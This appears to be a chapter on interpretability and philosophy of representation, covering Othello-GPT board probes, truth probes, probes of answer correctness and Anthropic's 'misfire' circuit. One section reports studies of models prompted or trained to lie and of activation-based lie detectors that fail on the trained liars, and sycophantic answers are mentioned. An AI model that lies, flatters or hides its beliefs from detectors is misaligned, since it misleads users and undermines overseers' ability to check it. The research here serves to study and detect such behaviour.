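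As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a flexible probe might have worked out the board for itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this worry in 2023. They found that linear probes could read the board after all, if the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". In a simplified version, one number in the activation could record the owner of the disc on a given square:

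| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Number in the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

Each colour goes with +1 half the time, so no weighted sum of this number can separate black from white. A researcher who took +1 to mean "black" would conclude that the network was wrong about half the discs, but if +1 means "mine", the network is right about all of them. There is good reason to prefer the reading without errors, since a player needs to know which discs are "mine" and which are "yours" to find a legal move.

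### Editing the decoded board

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the activation in small steps until the probe's output changed from, say, a white disc to a black one. They changed only the activation for the latest move in the list, and repeated the change at each layer from a middle layer onwards. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, and counted the illegal moves the network included and the legal ones it left out.

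Without editing, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 such errors when scored against the edited board. Editing reduced the average to 0.12. In a harder test with boards that could never arise in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect by moving activations along linear directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

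This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. It also shows that the representation can be wrong, which is all that Harding's third criterion requires, although in this case the experimenters introduced the error. After their edit, the network represents a black disc where the game has a white one, and it predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black.

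In one example, Li and colleagues changed the represented colour of a disc at one layer, but the probe found the original colour again at the next. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. This recovery need not involve any detection of error, although it resembles the self-correction that Bickhard asks for. The activations for earlier moves still contained the original information, and the next layer could copy it in again without comparing anything.

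The result may not extend to other games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models by building legal games designed to make them predict illegal moves. This was fairly easy with all the models, and the boards that linear probes decoded had only a limited causal connection with the predictions. An internal state can therefore track a chess position quite well but have little effect on the move the model predicts.

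### Does a wrong board explain an illegal move?

There does not seem to be any published experiment that traces one of Othello-GPT's own illegal moves to a wrongly represented square, corrects the square and thereby repairs the move. The closest recent work is by Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, who sort illegal moves into three types. If a false board state were responsible, each type would require a different mistake:

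| Illegal move | What the board state would have to get wrong |
|---|---|
| The square already has a disc on it | It represents the square as empty |
| The move traps no discs | It gives a disc the wrong owner or shows one on an empty square |
| The move would be legal only for the opponent | It reverses "mine" and "yours" across the board |

The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at the 58th move. The much lower figure of 0.01% counts a mistake only if the most probable move is illegal. Cao and colleagues used linear probes on the activations to determine whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. They also built a detector that needs no labels and relies on how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen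 legal one, was about 0.68, or 0.75 with the help of a sparse autoencoder. Guessing gives 0.5.

These results show that the activations track legality, but not why the network favoured an illegal move. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work. The network may have represented the board incorrectly beforehand, or it may have represented it correctly and misapplied the rules. A state that registers a move as illegal once it is in the list is compatible with both explanations.

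It would not be enough to find a wrongly decoded square next to an illegal move. An error rate of 1.7% amounts to about one square per board (0.017 × 64 = 1.1). If the errors were independent, 67% of boards would contain at least one, yet only one position in 10,000 leads the network to prefer an illegal move. So most wrongly decoded squares are either mistakes by the probe or mistakes that don't affect the preferred move. A convincing experiment would have to show that:

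- the illegal move would be legal on the decoded board;
- correcting the relevant square makes the illegal move less probable and legal moves more probable;
- correcting other wrongly decoded squares, by changes of the same size, does not have this effect.

The championship version makes far more illegal moves, which gives more cases to study, but its board is harder to read. The best flexible probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six per board. Cao and colleagues also cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network trained this way may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. Such a network might have no single state for the position that could be right or wrong.

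### Early probes for truth

Researchers have also looked for states that represent whether a sentence is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested them on topics that they had left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added statements with negations. These are their results for the model's last layer:

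| Topic | Accuracy on ordinary statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Accuracy on negated statements after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Companies | 72% | 56% | 57% |

If the probes' outputs were the model's beliefs, the model would often believe both that the earth orbits the sun and that it doesn't. Levinstein and Herrmann think the probes more likely learned to detect some other property, one that correlates with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones. The model's state would then represent that property accurately, and the researchers would be mistaken in calling it truth.

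Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to find beliefs without labels. Their method looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, so part of the penalty it tries to minimise is

(score of the statement + score of its negation − 1)²

This penalty is zero if the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.49 if they are 0.9 and 0.8. A second term discourages scores of 0.5 for both. But other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, also satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, failed in simple ways on new statements.

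### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, responded to these failures with four standards. A state is more like a belief the better it satisfies them:

- **Accuracy:** what researchers decode from the state is mostly true for statements on which they expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, cover combinations such as "A and B", and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
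- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses the state as one would use a belief to determine its output.

They illustrate use with a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made it recommend a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it uses the state. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effects depend on what else the model is doing. For example, true beliefs would also help a model trying to deceive someone.

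The standard of accuracy seems to conflict with the idea that a belief can be false. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 statements correctly and the other five incorrectly, including "Sydney is the capital of Australia". One probe reads a state that marks all 100 statements correctly but has no effect on the model's answers. Another reads the state that does affect the answers, and that state contains the five mistakes. Anyone who selected probes only by their accuracy would choose the first, and would tend to reject probes that reveal false beliefs.

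Herrmann and Levinstein deal with this partly by requiring accuracy only on well-settled questions where the model's training should have given it true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, which has to start with obvious matters such as whether it is raining. Once researchers can reliably decode beliefs on these questions, they can apply the same method to other subjects and look for systematic errors. The other standards also help. In the example, the second probe would do better on the standard of use.

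They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on misleading texts might have beliefs that are reasonable but mostly false. They rejected this standard for most models because reasonableness is hard to test and because true beliefs do more to explain a model's success. But they thought it might suit models whose developers have specially selected or invented the training data.

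Starting with settled questions is sensible, but on those questions "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by most people who write about it", so they can't show which of these a model's internal state represents. Common misconceptions would separate truth from popularity. But a model might well be wrong about them, so a researcher can't test accuracy by assuming that the model's beliefs about them are true. If the state for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is high, it could be a false belief or a correct record of what people say.

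Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for their purposes, because a model with a state that represents whether claims are true can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong value. They are right that such a model can be in error. But to find an actual error, researchers must first establish that the state represents truth, and the newest experiments suggest that this is difficult.

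### Which truths a probe can read

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of several models. In their main model, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on statements of that type from the fourth layer. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of almost zero, so they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one:

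| Statement | Is it true? | Is the city in the named country? | Score from an early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | High |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | Low |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | High |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | Low |

The score is wrong about every negated statement if it represents truth, but never wrong if it represents whether the city is in the named country. The second interpretation is clearly better here, since a network could plausibly compute where Paris is before it processes "not". Poulis and colleagues likewise conclude that the early layers have not yet computed whether the statement is true. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

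Other failures are harder to explain in this way. A probe trained on statements that count two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations carried some information about whether these statements were true. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

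High scores on new statements can also be misleading if the wording gives away the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes from a study by Marks and Tegmark with classifiers that use the words of each statement instead of a model's activations. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the classifiers had an accuracy of 0.49, while the probes reached 0.97 for both a 13-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model. This is strong evidence that the activations carry information about truth that the wording does not.

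The same comparison is less favourable for probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy from wording alone was 0.00, presumably because the number pairs that make one kind of statement true make the other false. The smaller model's probe scored 0.07, so it had learned almost the same misleading pattern. The larger model's probe scored 0.55, about the same as guessing.

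*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on any one of five types of truth work well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, do not work on those five. Training on all the types together produces a direction that works for all of them. This direction could reflect a general state for truth that narrow training fails to find, or the more varied training could have led the probe to combine several narrower states that the network itself does not combine.

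These experiments establish tracking over quite a wide range of statements. There is also some evidence of use, since Marks and Tegmark could change whether a model labelled a statement true or false by pushing its activations along the directions they had found. But the experiments were not designed to discover misrepresentation. Poulis and colleagues, for example, score their probes against the correct labels and don't examine the models' answers. If a probe classifies a false statement as true, they count this as the probe's error, even if the model has the fact wrong.

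### Right inside, wrong in the answer

If a model outputs "Sydney" while one of its internal states represents Canberra as Australia's capital, it misreports the capital without misrepresenting it. Evidence for such cases comes from probes that use a model's internal states to predict whether its answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that information about correctness is strongest at the words that give the answer, such as the name of the city. They then had models answer each question 30 times and used a probe to select one of the answers, which was sometimes correct even when the model usually got the question wrong.

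Suppose 24 of the 30 answers are "Sydney" and six are "Canberra". A majority vote would select "Sydney". If the probe gives "Canberra" a higher score, the activations contain information that the vote does not reflect. The difficulty of the question can't explain the higher score, because the question is the same for all 30 answers.

*Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, compared scores for answers computed from models' activations with scores computed from their output probabilities. The activation scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often, by an average of 40% in relative terms. For some questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

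The evidence supports a weaker claim than that the model knew the answer all along. The probe scores an answer that is already in the model's input, so the state that favours "Canberra" may not have existed when the model was about to write "Sydney". People can similarly recognise a name that they couldn't recall. The scores may also differ only slightly, say 0.55 for "Canberra" and 0.45 for "Sydney", which would suggest uncertainty more than a correct belief. Kevin Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that the advantage of probes over a model's answers often came from better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than from more answers that were both confident and correct.

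To show misreporting, one would also have to show that the later layers failed to use the correct state or used it wrongly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), whose lead author, Kenneth Li, also led the Othello study, shifted a model's activations in directions associated with true statements. On a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this raised the proportion of truthful answers by the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions therefore affect the output. But the intervention was the same for every question, so it did not correct a particular false state, and some of the gain could come from making the model more cautious in general.

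### When a model is told to lie

Deliberate falsehoods should provide clearer cases of misreporting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked normally and Sydney when told to lie, a natural interpretation is that it still represents the correct answer and only its report has changed.

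But the instruction comes before the answer and can affect any layer. It might change only how later layers use the internal state for Australia's capital, or it might change that state too. The model's ordinary answer shows only what happens without the instruction. *Did you lie?* sets a stricter requirement, that lie detectors be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. It concludes that most existing models trained to deceive don't meet this requirement, and it introduces 13 newly trained ones whose written reasoning gives some evidence that they hold the opposite belief.

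When a prompt told models to lie, lie detectors did better on more capable models. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models that had been trained to lie. These models may still represent the truth in a form the detectors can't read. Training may instead have changed the models' states so that they no longer represented the truth, but the models' written reasoning counts against this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives some support to the first explanation. It reports that the direction separating sycophantic from honest answers was further from the directions for other truths after chat training than before. So when a truth probe finds no correct state behind a false answer, that is only weak evidence that the model has the fact wrong.

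### Familiar names and "misfires"

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a mechanism behind some false answers in one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, broke down the model's activations into features, directions that each seem to stand for something, and traced how these features affect one another. In simplified form, the mechanism works like this:

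1. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it doesn't know are active by default.
2. A familiar name activates other features, which Lindsey and colleagues associate with known names and known answers.
3. These suppress the default features, and the model answers.

When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it said it didn't know. But when the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, it said Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence that the model uses these features, because changing them alters its behaviour in the way we would expect from their supposed content.

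Something similar can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default features even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. They call such cases "misfires" of the circuit.

An engine can misfire without representing anything, so the word implies only that the mechanism has failed to do what it should. Whether a state has also misrepresented something depends on its content:

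| What the known-answer features might represent | Is this true in the Karpathy case? | Where the mistake would be |
|---|---|---|
| The name is familiar | Yes | In later steps that treat familiarity as a reason to answer |
| The model can answer this question | No | In the features |
| Nothing, because they only suppress a refusal | Neither true nor false | In what the circuit does, not in a representation |

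The label "known answer" suggests the content in the second row, but researchers choose such labels by looking at when a feature is active and what it does. Williams and colleagues point out that the features researchers find also depend on the settings of the method they use. Different settings may split one feature into several narrower ones. If the known-answer features split into one for familiar names and another for familiar papers, the familiar-name feature could be right about Karpathy, and the supposed error might disappear.

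The model's training could give us a reason to say that the features misfired. Suppose fine-tuning included 100 questions about familiar people, and the model could answer 95 correctly. If the raters rewarded it for these answers and penalised the other five, the features persisted because they let the model answer when it could. On a theory like Millikan's, they would then represent that the model can answer, and they would be wrong about Karpathy's papers. A follower of Neander could reply that the features respond only to familiar names and so made no mistake. If the raters didn't notice the five wrong answers, training rewarded the model for answering whenever the name was familiar, and we would have much less reason to think that anything misfired.

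Lowering the activation of the features in the Karpathy case would test whether they caused the false answer. If the model then said that it didn't know, its answer would be better, but this would not settle what the features represent. The answer would improve in the same way if the features had correctly represented the name as familiar and later layers had relied on them too much.

A more informative test would compare two questions about Karpathy, one that the model can answer and one that it can't. If the features were equally active for both, they would seem to represent how familiar the name is. If they were usually much less active for questions the model couldn't answer, their high activity for the question about his papers would look like a mistake about what the model could answer. That mistake would explain why the model answered, but not why it named that particular paper. Explaining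 that would require finding another state, which might represent Karpathy as the paper's author or just associate his name with its subject.
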